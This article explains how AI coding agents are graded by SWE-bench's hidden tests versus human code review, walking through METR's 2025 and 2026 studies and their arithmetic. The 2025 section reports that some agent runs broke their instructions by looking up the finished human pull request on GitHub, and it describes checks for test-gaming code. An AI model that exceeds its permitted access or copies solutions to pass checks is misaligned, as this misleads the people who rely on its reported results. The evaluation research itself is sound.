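# Automated tests and expert review as graders of AI software engineering

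## How is an AI coding attempt graded, by tests and by people?

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. There are two ways to grade its attempts. Algorithmic scoring runs code, usually a set of tests, and records whether the attempt passes; no person exercises judgement at that point. In holistic grading, an experienced developer reviews the whole attempt and decides whether it could be added to the project without substantial extra work. Many of the best-known benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a grading procedure) use only algorithmic scoring.

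Automated tests and expert reviewers often disagree about the same piece of work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two in its *Research Update* of August 2025 and again in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). In both studies, reviewers rejected much of the code that had passed the tests.

Most of the vocabulary comes from open-source development, where anyone may read a project's code and propose changes to it. The code is stored in a repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature files an issue. To resolve the issue, a developer writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and submits it as a pull request (PR). A maintainer, a developer with authority over the project, then merges the PR into the main code, asks for changes or rejects it. A patch is mergeable if the reviewer judges it good enough to add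 to the main code.

### One task through SWE-bench

The best-known example of test grading is *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from projects where a developer who fixes a bug usually adds a test that would have caught it. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that a maintainer had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. This left 11,407 candidates, which trial runs of the tests narrowed to 2,294 tasks.

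One of these tasks comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that HuberRegressor, a component that fits a line to data while limiting the influence of outliers, crashed when the input consisted of true/false values. The user expected the library to convert them to numbers, as its ordinary linear regression already did. A developer fixed the bug and added a test for it, and the project merged both.

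To turn this history into a task, the researchers split the human PR in two. The changes to the program became the golden patch, the reference solution. The changes to the test files became the test patch. They then took the code as it stood before the fix, added the test patch and ran the tests, applied the golden patch, and ran the tests again. Comparing the two runs gave them two lists:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it. They check that the bug is gone. The HuberRegressor task has one.
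- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times. They check that the fix has not broken what used to work. The HuberRegressor task has nine.

The researchers discarded any candidate task with no fail-to-pass test because it was useless for grading. The median task in the final set has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The model under evaluation gets the text of the issue and the code before the fix, but not the tests, which is why they are called hidden tests. In the run that Jimenez and colleagues describe, the researchers gave Claude 2 the files that the human fix had edited, and it wrote its patch in one attempt. A current agent has to find the right file itself. It works inside a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. Brand and Denain (2025) argue in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the choice of scaffold affects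 the score about as much as the model does.

Claude 2's patch added a small new method that converts true/false data to floating-point numbers, and called that method at the start of the fitting routine. Grading such a patch takes four steps:

1. Restore the repository to its state before the fix and install it with the matching versions of its dependencies.
2. Apply the test patch, then the model's patch.
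3. Run the test files and read each test's result from the log.
4. Check that every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test appears in the log as passed. A missing test counts as a failure.

There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores zero, the same as a patch that does nothing. Claude 2's patch passed all ten tests, so the task counted as solved.

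Brand and Denain point out that the third step runs only the test files that the human author edited, not the project's whole test suite. If a patch to HuberRegressor broke a distant part of scikit-learn, the grader would not detect it.

Most scores that companies publish are for a subset called SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks in 2024, three engineers to a task, and kept 500. The engineers estimated that an experienced developer who knew the code could finish about 90% of those 500 in under an hour. OpenAI says it has stopped reporting the score chiefly because of flawed tests and because models had seen solutions in training.

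### What a maintainer checks

Suppose instead that a human contributor had sent Claude 2's patch to scikit-learn as an ordinary pull request. The project's automated checks would run first. Then a maintainer would read the changes, leave comments and perhaps ask for revisions, and this would continue until the maintainer merged the patch or gave up on it. Passing the tests gets a patch as far as human review. The Academy Software Foundation's *Code Review Best Practices*, written for open-source projects in the film industry, tells contributors to pass the automated checks before they submit, to avoid wasting reviewers' attention.

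Large projects publish what they want reviewers to look at, and the lists overlap a good deal:

- Whether the code does what its author intended, including on awkward input. NumPy, the numerical library for Python, has its reviewers ask about empty arrays and about values that are infinite or not numbers at all.
- Whether the design suits the rest of the system and whether the code could be simpler. Both questions stand near the top of the guide that Google gives its own engineers.
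- Whether the PR brings adequate tests of its own.
- Whether the documentation is up to date and follows the project's format.
- Whether names are clear, comments are useful and the style matches the style guide. scikit-learn wants comments that explain why the code does something, and no comments that state the obvious.
- Whether the PR keeps to its subject. Changes to unrelated lines make a PR harder to review, and scikit-learn forbids them.

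Claude 2's patch does well on the first item and poorly on the second. The fitting routine already called a shared function that checks the input data and has an option for converting data types. The human fix used that option, while Claude 2 wrote a new method for the same job. Jimenez and colleagues judged its patch correct but noted that it could be more efficient and might bring "stylistic and organizational inconsistencies" into the code. A maintainer might well have sent it back with a one-line comment, but that is a guess, because no scikit-learn reviewer was asked.

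Researchers who grade holistically have to reduce this process to a verdict. In its 2025 study, METR marked each attempt on five points: core functionality, test coverage, documentation, formatting (including automated style checks), and any other quality problem serious enough to block a merge. An attempt counted as mergeable only if it failed none of them. This is stricter than real review in one respect, since a human contributor can normally respond to comments and try again, while the agent gets only one attempt.

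### Why tests became the standard

Although review covers much more, nearly everybody grades with tests, mostly because they take less work. Once written, tests can be reused and run quickly, and METR notes that grading a new system with them requires no manual review. Comparing ten models on 500 tasks requires 5,000 verdicts. Tests can produce these using only computing time, while review would require skilled people to read 5,000 pieces of code. OpenAI does use trained reviewers for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that experts write privately, and describes the approach as "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

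Tests are also repeatable. The same patch should get the same result whenever and wherever it is tested, as long as the software environment stays the same. Some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because of the operating system or Python version. Two maintainers, by contrast, may reasonably disagree about whether a function is too long.

Tests are also used because training requires far more grading than any team of reviewers could do. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output that scored well. METR suspects that models trained this way may become better at work that a program can score than at other work, in which case test scores would overstate how useful the models are in practice. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

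A test runs the code on some input and compares the result with an expected one. Two patches that behave identically on every tested input therefore get the same grade, even if they differ in other ways. For example, a patch with no documentation scores the same as one with excellent documentation, because documentation is prose that has no effect when the program runs, and it is hard to write a test for its quality. A patch that copies an existing function under a new name also scores the same as one that reuses the original.

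Some of these properties can be measured automatically in other ways. Jimenez and colleagues tried counting the independent paths through the code, a standard measure of complexity, for a patch that Claude 2 had written for the web library requests. The patch solved the problem in 6 lines, compared with 11 in the human solution, but it raised the count for an important and widely used class from 3 to 5. SWE-bench does not include this count in its grades. The same researchers warned in 2023 that tests alone could not guarantee reliable results, because they had found that model-written code was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human code.

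### Two verdicts on one attempt

When researchers apply both methods to the same attempts, each attempt lands in one of four cells. Here are 100 invented attempts:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Tests fail | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The pass rate is 55% and the acceptance rate is 35%. The 30 attempts that succeeded on both counts belong to both rates, so they cancel when one subtracts, and what remains is an identity:

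pass rate − acceptance rate = share passed but refused − share failed but acceptable

With the numbers in the table, 55 − 35 = 25 − 5 = 20 percentage points.

The gap is a net figure, so it can be small even when the two methods often disagree. If there had been 25 attempts in the "failed but acceptable" cell instead of 5, and 20 instead of 40 that failed both ways, the pass rate and the acceptance rate would both be 55% and the gap would be zero, although tests and reviewers would disagree on half of the attempts.

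The gap also differs from the refusal rate among passing attempts. In the table, reviewers refuse 25 of the 55 attempts that passed the tests, or 45%, while the acceptance rate in the same data is 20 points lower than the pass rate.

To save maintainers' time, a study may have them review only the attempts that pass the tests and assume they would reject the rest. METR did this in its main 2026 analysis, after a small check on failing patches. In the invented example, 5 attempts fail the tests but are acceptable to reviewers. Counting them as rejected would lower the acceptance rate to 30% and widen the gap to 25 points.

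### Wrong code and unmeasured requirements

Some of the 25 attempts that passed the tests but were rejected by reviewers are functionally wrong, because the bug is still there in some form or the patch has broken something else. A patch that passes the tests without doing what the task asked is a false accept. For example, an agent could fix the HuberRegressor crash by changing the shared input-checking function, and break another component that relies on it. All ten tests could still pass, because they cover only HuberRegressor.

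Other refused attempts work, but they lack documentation, duplicate existing code or ignore the project's conventions. The tests were right to pass these attempts, because they measure only whether the code works, and the maintainer refused them for failing a different requirement. METR had maintainers give their main reason for each refusal, and the options followed this division fairly closely, with core functionality failure and damage to other code separate from poor code quality.

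The distinction matters because, among attempts that pass the tests but are refused, better tests can remove only the false accepts. Suppose that 10 of the 25 passed-but-refused attempts are wrong and 15 work but fall short on quality, and that 3 of the 40 attempts that failed both ways work but are badly written. Perfect tests, which pass every patch that does what the task asked and no others, would fail the 10 wrong attempts and pass both the 5 acceptable ones that used to fail and the 3 badly written ones. The pass rate would become 30 + 15 + 5 + 3 = 53%, the acceptance rate would still be 35%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 18. If reviewers also never accept broken code, the whole remaining gap consists of working code that the project would still refuse.

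The opposite error is the false reject, a patch that does what the task asked but fails the tests. If the reviewers judged correctly, the 5 acceptable failures in the table are false rejects, and so are the 3 attempts that work but are badly written. Counting only the "failed but acceptable" cell would miss those 3. Reviewers also make mistakes. If a maintainer overlooks a bug that the tests also missed, the false accept is counted among the patches that both methods accepted, where it is very hard to find.

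It can also be hard to tell whether a patch is wrong or only misses a requirement that the tests don't measure. In another SWE-bench task from requests, a user reported a crash when the name of the request method was a Unicode string. SWE-Llama 13b, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for the benchmark, converted the name with Python's ordinary string function, and its patch passed all 81 tests. The human fix used the project's own helper for such conversions. Jimenez and colleagues expected a human reviewer to dislike the inconsistency. They also found that the helper handles string cases that the issue never mentioned, and they doubted that the model's patch would hold up against future problems. Whether the patch is wrong or only inelegant depends on how much one thinks the issue required, so any count of false accepts depends on that judgment too.

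## What did METR find when it reviewed 18 tasks by hand in 2025?

In August 2025 METR published a study in which an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from two open-source projects. Across all its runs, the agent passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and concluded that none could be merged without further work.

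Newer models have replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scores are out of date. The study is still useful because METR published its marks for each kind of failure and some of the code, so readers can see where the automated tests and the manual review disagreed.

### The tasks

All 18 tasks were real issues that developers on the two projects had already resolved. METR took them from its earlier trial of developer productivity, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In that trial, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 issues and recorded how long they spent on each, both before and after a colleague reviewed the pull request. The 18 issues had taken between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. The developers reported these times themselves, and some may include help from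 AI because the trial allowed AI tools on a random selection of issues.

Fifteen of the tasks came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library for numerical computing with about 8 million lines of code. The other three came from hypothesis, a Python tool of about 100,000 lines that generates input data for tests. METR considered only issues whose human author had written unit tests, which are small tests that each check one piece of behaviour. It started with the shortest issue and worked up, which is probably why the 18 tasks took less time than the trial's average of two hours per issue.

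These tasks were still much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. METR later reported that the human patches for them changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the sample it used for its 2026 study. Much of a patch to stdlib is not program logic. For one task described below, the human author needed about 40 lines for the function itself, but METR notes that the pull request also required a significant amount of other code.

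An agent working alone cannot ask a colleague what an issue means, so a vague description could make a task impossible. METR read all the issues and judged that an agent could solve them without private knowledge. Both projects hold their discussions in public, and METR found the code well organised and well documented.

### How METR ran and graded the agent

For each task, METR restored the project to its state just before the human fix and installed the software it depended on, so that the agent could start on the issue at once. The agent used a basic ReAct scaffold from Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluating models. In ReAct, the model reasons about what to do, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. The agent could view, search and edit files and run Python and shell commands, but METR hid the human author's tests from it. METR spent a few hours adjusting the agent's instructions,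 mainly so that it would test its work and submit it correctly.

As in SWE-bench, a run passed the algorithmic grade only if it passed every test case, in this case those the human author had written for the issue. For the holistic grade, METR picked one run per task at random, but ran out of time for three tasks, which left 15 pull requests. A reviewer marked whether each pull request had each of METR's five kinds of failure, any one of which ruled out a merge.

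The reviewers were METR staff who did not maintain either project. They could compare the AI's work with the human solution, but a maintainer might have noticed more breaches of convention or accepted some that METR marked. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written everything they read. METR did not review any human pull requests in the same way, so we don't know how many would have passed. METR changed all three of these things in its 2026 study.

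Before counting the results, METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human pull request on GitHub, where the code is hosted. Both projects are public and the agent had internet access, but its instructions forbade it to look at any code newer than its starting point. An agent that has read the finished solution can pass the tests by copying it, so passing doesn't show whether it could have written the solution itself. The copy could also include the human author's documentation and style, which would make the manual grade uninformative too.

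After finding such a run, METR checked all the other runs on the same issue and discarded a few more. It does not describe checking the unreviewed runs on the remaining issues, so the 38% may still include some copied solutions. METR also looked for code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, which is a cruder kind of cheating. It found none, as expected, since the agent never sees the tests.

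### The results

Four of the 15 reviewed pull requests (27%) passed all the tests. This is the figure to compare with the outcome of the review, because the 38% pass rate for all runs includes runs that nobody reviewed. Both figures are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±19 percentage points for all runs and ±20 for the reviewed ones.

On the same 15 attempts, the pass rate was 27% and the acceptance rate was zero, a gap of 27 percentage points. Because reviewers accepted nothing, the gap equals the pass rate. An agent that passed the tests on twice as many attempts and still failed every review would have produced a gap twice as wide.

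Fifteen rejections don't prove that the agent could never succeed, but METR's first chart of the results gave the agent's zero pass rate a margin of error of zero. METR corrected this shortly after publication. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says more cautiously that the agent's code "very rarely passed manual review".

METR published the percentage of runs with each kind of failure, separately for runs that failed the tests and runs that passed them. The counts in brackets are calculated from those percentages.

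| Kind of failure | Failed the tests (11 runs) | Passed the tests (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% (11) | 25% (1) |
| Major parts of the work lack adequate tests | 91% (10) | 100% (4) |
| Key documentation missing or below project standards | 89% (8 of 9) | 75% (3) |
| Problems with formatting, type annotations or automated style checks | 73% (8) | 75% (3) |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% (7) | 50% (2) |

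The documentation figure for failing runs leaves out two tasks that required no documentation.

All 15 pull requests had at least three of these problems, nine had at least four, and three had all five. METR points out that each problem might be easy to fix by itself, for instance by telling the agent it forgot the documentation. But even if the agent had eliminated any two of the five problems, every pull request would still have had at least one left.

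Passing the tests was also a poor guide to everything except whether the code worked. Runs that passed and runs that failed both averaged three problems each outside core functionality. METR saw no major difference between the two groups on these problems, though it warned that the sample was small. The runs showed no sign that working code usually comes with good documentation and style, which would have let a test score serve as a rough measure of overall quality.

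The reviewer marked core functionality as missing or wrong in one of the four runs that passed every test (first row of the table). If the reviewer was right, this was a false accept. METR does not describe the fault, but it acknowledges that the human authors' tests may miss some edge cases, although it considered test coverage in these projects generally excellent. The other three passing runs did what the task asked, but METR rejected them for other reasons. Perfect tests would therefore have lowered the pass rate on these 15 attempts from 27% to 20%, and METR would still have rejected every pull request that passed.

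METR found no false rejects. The reviewers judged that all 11 runs that failed the tests also had faulty core functionality. This agreement may be partly automatic, because a reviewer who starts from a failed test is likely to conclude that the code is wrong and less likely to ask whether the test was too strict. In the one failing run that METR describes in detail, the fault it identifies in the code is also what made two of the tests fail.

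### Correct code that METR still refused

One stdlib task was to write `sliceGraphemeClusters( str, start, end )`, a function that cuts a piece out of a string, counting in grapheme clusters. A grapheme cluster is what a reader would regard as one character. JavaScript's built-in slicing function counts in units of storage, and a single visible character can take up several of them. The emoji of a family of four, for example, consists of four emoji and some invisible joining characters.

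Both versions first need to know how many clusters the string contains. The human author got this number from a function that stdlib already had:

```javascript
numClusters = numGraphemeClusters( str );
```

Counting clusters is all that function does, as stdlib's *string-num-grapheme-clusters* documentation shows. The agent did not use it. It wrote a helper of its own, which walks through the string and lists the boundaries between clusters, and then worked out the number from the list:

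```javascript
breaks = findAllBreaks( str );
count = breaks.length + 1;

if ( count === 0 ) {
	return '';
}
```

This gives the right answer, but the last three lines never have any effect, because a list cannot have fewer than zero entries, so `count` is always at least 1. The agent also began its function with nine lines that check each argument's type, which METR called redundant. The new function was meant to join the group that stdlib's *String Manipulation* documentation calls "base", meaning lower-level functions, and the human author included no such checks. Including its helper and comments, the agent's code is about 90 lines long, roughly twice the length of the human version.

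The 26 tests for this task were thorough, covering ten categories that included empty strings, positions counted backwards from the end, and emoji with different skin tones. The agent's code passed them all. METR took this as strong evidence that the code was correct and judged the two versions functionally identical, but it marked the pull request down on the other four points (tests, documentation, formatting and code quality). METR estimated that a person could fix these problems in 15 minutes.

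The duplicated work matters to a maintainer because anyone who later corrects how the project counts clusters will have to remember that this function counts them separately.

### Behaviour that nobody had specified

A second stdlib task asked for a `forEach` function. It takes an array, or an object that resembles an array, and calls another function once for each element. If the input already has a `forEach` method, the new function should hand the work over to that method, and otherwise it should loop through the elements itself. The human author wrote this loop:

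```javascript
for ( i = 0; i < x.length; i++ ) {
	clbk.call( thisArg, x[ i ], i, x );
}
```

The agent's loop runs through the same positions, but it puts a condition around the call:

```javascript
if (i in x) {
	fcn.call(thisArg, x[i], i, x);
}
```

The agent's version differs from the human version in two ways. Its line `if (i in x)` skips any position where the input has no element, whereas the human version calls the function there anyway. It also returns the input after the loop (`return x`), so a programmer can chain another operation onto the call, while the human version returns nothing.

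The issue does not settle either point. Neither do the six tests, because none of them uses an input with gaps or checks what the function returns. METR's reviewer did not find the right behaviour obvious and recorded no problem with core functionality.

Existing practice is no more help. MDN, a reference site for web developers, documents that JavaScript's built-in `forEach` returns nothing and skips gaps. stdlib has a similar function elsewhere in the library, and according to stdlib's *forEach* documentation it does the opposite on both points. The human author and the agent each followed one precedent on one point and the other precedent on the other:

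| Function | What it returns | What its loop does with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript's built-in `forEach` | Nothing | Skips them |
| stdlib's similar function | The input | Includes them |
| Human author's version | Nothing | Includes them |
| Agent's version | The input | Skips them |

The two versions treat gaps differently only when the input is an array-like object with no `forEach` method. Ordinary JavaScript arrays have one built in, so both versions call it, and it skips gaps.

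So the agent passed partly because the human author's tests didn't check that the function returns nothing. One more line with that check would have failed the agent for a choice that the issue left open. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the code would have scored zero even though METR considered its core functionality acceptable.

METR refused this pull request too, for inadequate tests, documentation and formatting. It estimated the repair at 30 minutes.

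### How much work was left

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each of the 15 pull requests mergeable. For the four that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, and the shortest estimate was 15 minutes, for fixing `sliceGraphemeClusters`. These averages imply about 48 minutes for the runs that had failed.

These figures are less certain than the test results. METR's staff estimated them by comparing the agent's work with the human pull request, without asking the people who wrote the original code, and METR calls them very rough and subjective. It also notes that 26 minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the human authors needed on average. That average covers issues of very different lengths, so if the agent passed the tests mostly on the shorter ones, the repairs would take more than a third of the original time.

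Even as rough guesses, the estimates separate nearly finished pull requests from hopeless ones, which neither verdict does. One of the hypothesis tasks is a good example. A user wanted the tool to generate sample values for a type alias, which is a new name that a programmer gives to an existing kind of data. The agent solved this with a line that looks up the original type and generates values for that:

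```python
return _from_type(thing.__value__)
```

This handles the case in the issue. But hypothesis also lets users register their own way of generating values for a type, and the human author's code checks for that first. The agent's code doesn't, so it failed the last two tests. METR marked the core functionality as faulty and found the tests and documentation inadequate, but had no complaint about formatting or code quality. It estimated that the repair would take 20 minutes, 10 minutes less than for the `forEach` pull request that had passed every test.

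Counting the kinds of failure is no better a way to measure the remaining work. `sliceGraphemeClusters` had four kinds of failure and needed 15 minutes of work, while `forEach` had three and needed 30 minutes.

### METR's caveats

Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors, and METR considers strict standards for documentation, tests and style extremely important at that scale. stdlib advertises its code to users as the most thorough, documented and tested available. Many other software projects demand much less, and METR thinks agents may do better there on everything besides functionality. Three of the 15 pull requests in the table (20%) would have been acceptable, by METR's marks, to a project that cared only whether the code worked. That would close most of the gap, but the agent would still not seem reliable, because the other 12 pull requests did not work properly.

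METR also chose the tasks because they had good tests, which it needed for the comparison. Much ordinary code has few tests or none. An issue whose author could write many explicit tests probably has a clear specification, which should make it easier for an agent. If so, the agent might score below 38% on typical issues, even where style doesn't matter. Good tests also catch more errors. More faulty pull requests might have passed weaker tests, but METR had no tasks with weaker tests to check this.

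METR does not regard the results as an upper limit on what agents could do, because the agent it tested was fairly basic. METR did not give it much computing power for trying several approaches in parallel, or tools designed for this model. METR suggests that a better scaffold could have produced substantially better results, and that instructions written for each project, with good examples, might have helped to close the gap. Its reviewers also saw the agent make decent, though incomplete, progress on the parts of the work that the tests ignored.

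## Do project maintainers accept patches that pass SWE-bench's tests?

In a study that METR published in March 2026, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 265 AI patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They rejected about 60% of them. They also rejected about a third of the human patches that METR had mixed in, all of which their projects had already merged. METR therefore corrected the AI figures for the maintainers' strictness and concluded that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass.

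METR lists five advances over its 2025 review of 18 tasks. They are the first five rows of this table.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | METR staff | Four active maintainers of the projects |
| Source of the tasks | Issues from a trial of developer productivity | SWE-bench Verified, whose scores are widely known |
| Sample | 18 tasks, one model | 95 tasks, five models |
| Human patches reviewed for comparison | None | 47 |
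| Did reviewers know that an AI wrote the patch? | Yes | METR did not tell them |
| Average size of the human patch | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Did a patch need adequate tests of its own? | Yes | No |

METR warns that the two studies' results are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 tasks were much harder, as the sizes of the human patches suggest. The difference in the last row also complicates the comparison, since inadequate tests were enough to rule out all four pull requests that passed the hidden tests in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in both studies, and maintainers accepted some of its patches in 2026, whereas METR staff had accepted none in 2025. Because the model was the same, the difference in acceptance must come from the tasks, the standard and the reviewers.

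### The patches and the reviewers

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing framework pytest. METR recruited them by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers judged their reviews to be high-quality.

The maintainers' projects are three of the 12 in SWE-bench Verified. According to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, 44 of the benchmark's issues come from Sphinx, 32 from scikit-learn and 19 from pytest. These add up to 95, the number in METR's study, so the study covered every issue from the three projects. It covered none of the 231 from Django, a framework for building websites that supplies almost half of the benchmark's tasks.

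METR checked whether the sample was typical by comparing the models' test scores on the 95 issues with their scores on all 500. The scores were close, so the sampled issues were about as hard for the agents as the rest of the benchmark. But the comparison uses only test scores, so it doesn't show whether Django's maintainers would have been as strict as these four.

METR used existing patches from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs models on many benchmarks, instead of running agents itself. All five models had worked in the same scaffold. Epoch's test scores tend to be lower than those developers report for their own models, and METR thinks Epoch's scaffold may be less optimised for high scores. It guesses that this affects test scores and acceptance rates about equally. METR excluded the roughly 2% of patches that were corrupted.

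The maintainers reviewed every remaining patch that had passed the tests. METR counted failing patches as refused without review, except for 31 patches on 27 issues that maintainers reviewed in a pilot and a secondary check. On one of those issues, they found that the tests had rejected a valid patch. The 296 AI patches that METR reports are the 265 passing patches plus these 31.

### The review

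To make the procedure resemble ordinary code review, METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, with the code restored to its state at the time of the issue. Maintainers received the patches in waves, with no more than one patch per issue in each wave. METR mixed the AI patches with the 47 golden patches, a random half of the human solutions to the 95 issues.

The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the pull requests, but METR did not tell them which ones, or that the projects had already merged those. They may have guessed anyway, because AI-written code often has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a patch from the project's history. METR does not claim that the maintainers were unable to tell.

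METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions:

- They had to work without continuous integration, the automated system that runs a project's tests and style checks on each new pull request. It does not work on such old versions of the code. METR told the maintainers instead that the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests.
- They were to ignore missing tests, because the agents' instructions had not asked for proper ones.

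The second exception favoured the agents, and so did METR's decision to remove stray debugging files from their patches. The effect of the first exception is harder to judge. The agents could not correct their patches in response to style checks, as human contributors can, so maintainers may have rejected some patches for faults that a tool would have caught. But a maintainer who hears that a patch has passed its tests may also check less carefully for bugs.

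Forgiving missing tests may have made little difference, though. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' fixes for performance problems, detected no association between including a test in a fix and getting the fix merged. Performance fixes may be a special case, because tests that reliably detect slow code are hard to write, and in most of the merged fixes the tests also passed on the unfixed code.

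The maintainers either accepted each pull request or requested changes. If they requested changes, they chose a main reason and explained it in writing. They also estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%, and said how confident they were in their decision.

### Acceptance rates before and after the correction

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 golden patches (68%), although the same projects had already merged that code. Most of the refusals seem to have been over small matters, since the maintainers rated the golden patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR takes this as a sign that whether a nearly mergeable patch is accepted depends partly on the individual maintainer.

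A raw acceptance rate depends on both the maintainers' strictness and the quality of the agents' work. To correct for strictness, METR divides each rate by the rate that golden patches achieve under the same grading method. On the corrected scale, an agent scores 100% if maintainers accept its patches as often as they accept golden ones.

Averaged over the five models, the raw acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.2). After the division, METR reports a gap of 24.2 points (standard error 2.7).

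The averages behind these gaps follow from a little arithmetic. Dividing by 0.68 raises any number by about 47%. It also narrowed the gap by 10.7 points, so the average raw acceptance rate must have been about 10.7 ÷ 0.47 = 23%. Adding the 34.9 points back gives an average test score of about 58%. With these rounded figures, METR's correction looks like this:

- Test score: 58% ÷ 1.00 = 58%, because every golden patch passes the tests.
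- Acceptance rate: 23% ÷ 0.68 = 34%.
- Gap: 58 − 34 = 24 points, compared with 58 − 23 = 35 points before the correction.

Because METR counts every failing patch as refused, the raw gap is the share of all attempts that passed the tests but that a maintainer refused. Maintainers refused 35 of every 58 passing attempts, or about 60%, which is roughly 160 of the 265 patches. They would have refused about 85 if they had refused these patches at the same rate as golden patches.

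The corrected gap is nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which patches were sampled. The standard error does not include the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches.

Published accounts of the study differ on the share of passing patches that maintainers would reject. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts it between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the raw rates. METR intends its "roughly half" as the share after the correction, but its averages imply a somewhat lower share of about 40% (24 of 58).

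The maintainers' verdicts measure how much of the agents' work a project could merge as it stood. They don't fairly compare agents with human developers, because the golden patches had already been through review, while the agents' patches were first drafts. METR does not present them as such a comparison, and it thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems.

### Why maintainers refused passing patches

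Maintainers could choose among three main reasons for refusing a patch: it did not resolve the issue correctly or had bugs (core functionality), it broke other code in the project, or its code was verbose, badly styled or against the project's standards (code quality). METR's chart of the outcomes has a fourth category for refusals without a documented reason.

METR published four of the reviews as examples. Maintainers refused two of the patches for code quality, one for core functionality and one for breaking other code. The patches refused for code quality work but fall short of the project's standards, while the one refused for core functionality is a false accept. A patch that breaks other code can also pass if the damage lies outside the test files that SWE-bench runs.

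According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors that the tests had missed, though stricter tests could in principle have caught them. Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at Azul, which makes a Java platform, told LeadDev that maintainers rarely gave damage to other code as their reason for rejecting a patch.

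Ritter also argued that refusals for code quality are a matter of the maintainer's opinion about good style. The results for the golden patches partly answer this objection, because the same four people, applying the same opinions, accepted 68% of those patches but only about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Taste can explain the difference only if the AI patches went against it more often, and in that case an agent would have to adapt to the maintainers' taste to get its work merged, as human contributors do.

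Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. In the table, "success" means that a patch passed the tests and a maintainer accepted it.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests (of 95 issues) | What METR observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the older version) | 30 | Starting point for the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more successes than 3.5 Sonnet, but also more refusals of passing patches for core functionality |
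| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more successes than 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts moved from failing the tests to refusal for code quality alone |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Substantially weaker code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly an improvement in code quality over Opus 4 |

Nine more patches passed the tests with Claude Opus 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the number that a project could merge barely rose. Either count alone misses part of the change. The reasons for refusal show that Opus 4 produced working code more often, but much of that code was still not good enough for the maintainers.

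Maintainers also found GPT-5's patches much less usable than those from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, although the three models had nearly equal test scores, within three patches of each other in the table. When METR dropped GPT-5 and repeated its analysis with only the four Claude models, which had been state of the art when they came out, the average corrected gap fell from 24.2 points to 20.6. That drop implies that GPT-5's own gap was about 39 points.

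That difference applies to GPT-5 in Epoch's scaffold, on small fixes to three Python projects. With different instructions, the same model might write code that maintainers like better. The finer comparisons between the Claude models are also less certain, because each is based on at most 63 passing patches and a few different verdicts would change it.

### Would a more lenient standard change the result?

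In the main analysis, a patch that needs one small correction counts as refused, just like a patch that does not work. METR therefore tried a more lenient standard, under which a patch succeeds if it passes the tests and the maintainer rates it as more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

METR calls the results very similar to those of the main analysis, but the unadjusted figures differ. The gap between the test score and the maintainers' verdict is 23.8 points (standard error 2.0) under the lenient standard, compared with 34.9 points when only an actual acceptance counts. Assuming that every accepted patch also cleared the 80% mark, the 11-point difference consists of patches that the maintainers refused but considered nearly finished. These make up about a third of the refused patches that had passed the tests. The rest were further from finished, so pickiness over final details cannot explain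 most of the refusals.

METR also checked whether the order of the reviews mattered, because a maintainer who had already seen a good solution to an issue might be harsher on the next one. All five models had attempted the same issues, so a maintainer could see an issue as many as six times, including once with the golden patch. METR used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how the chance of acceptance changed with each later wave, holding the model and the issue constant.

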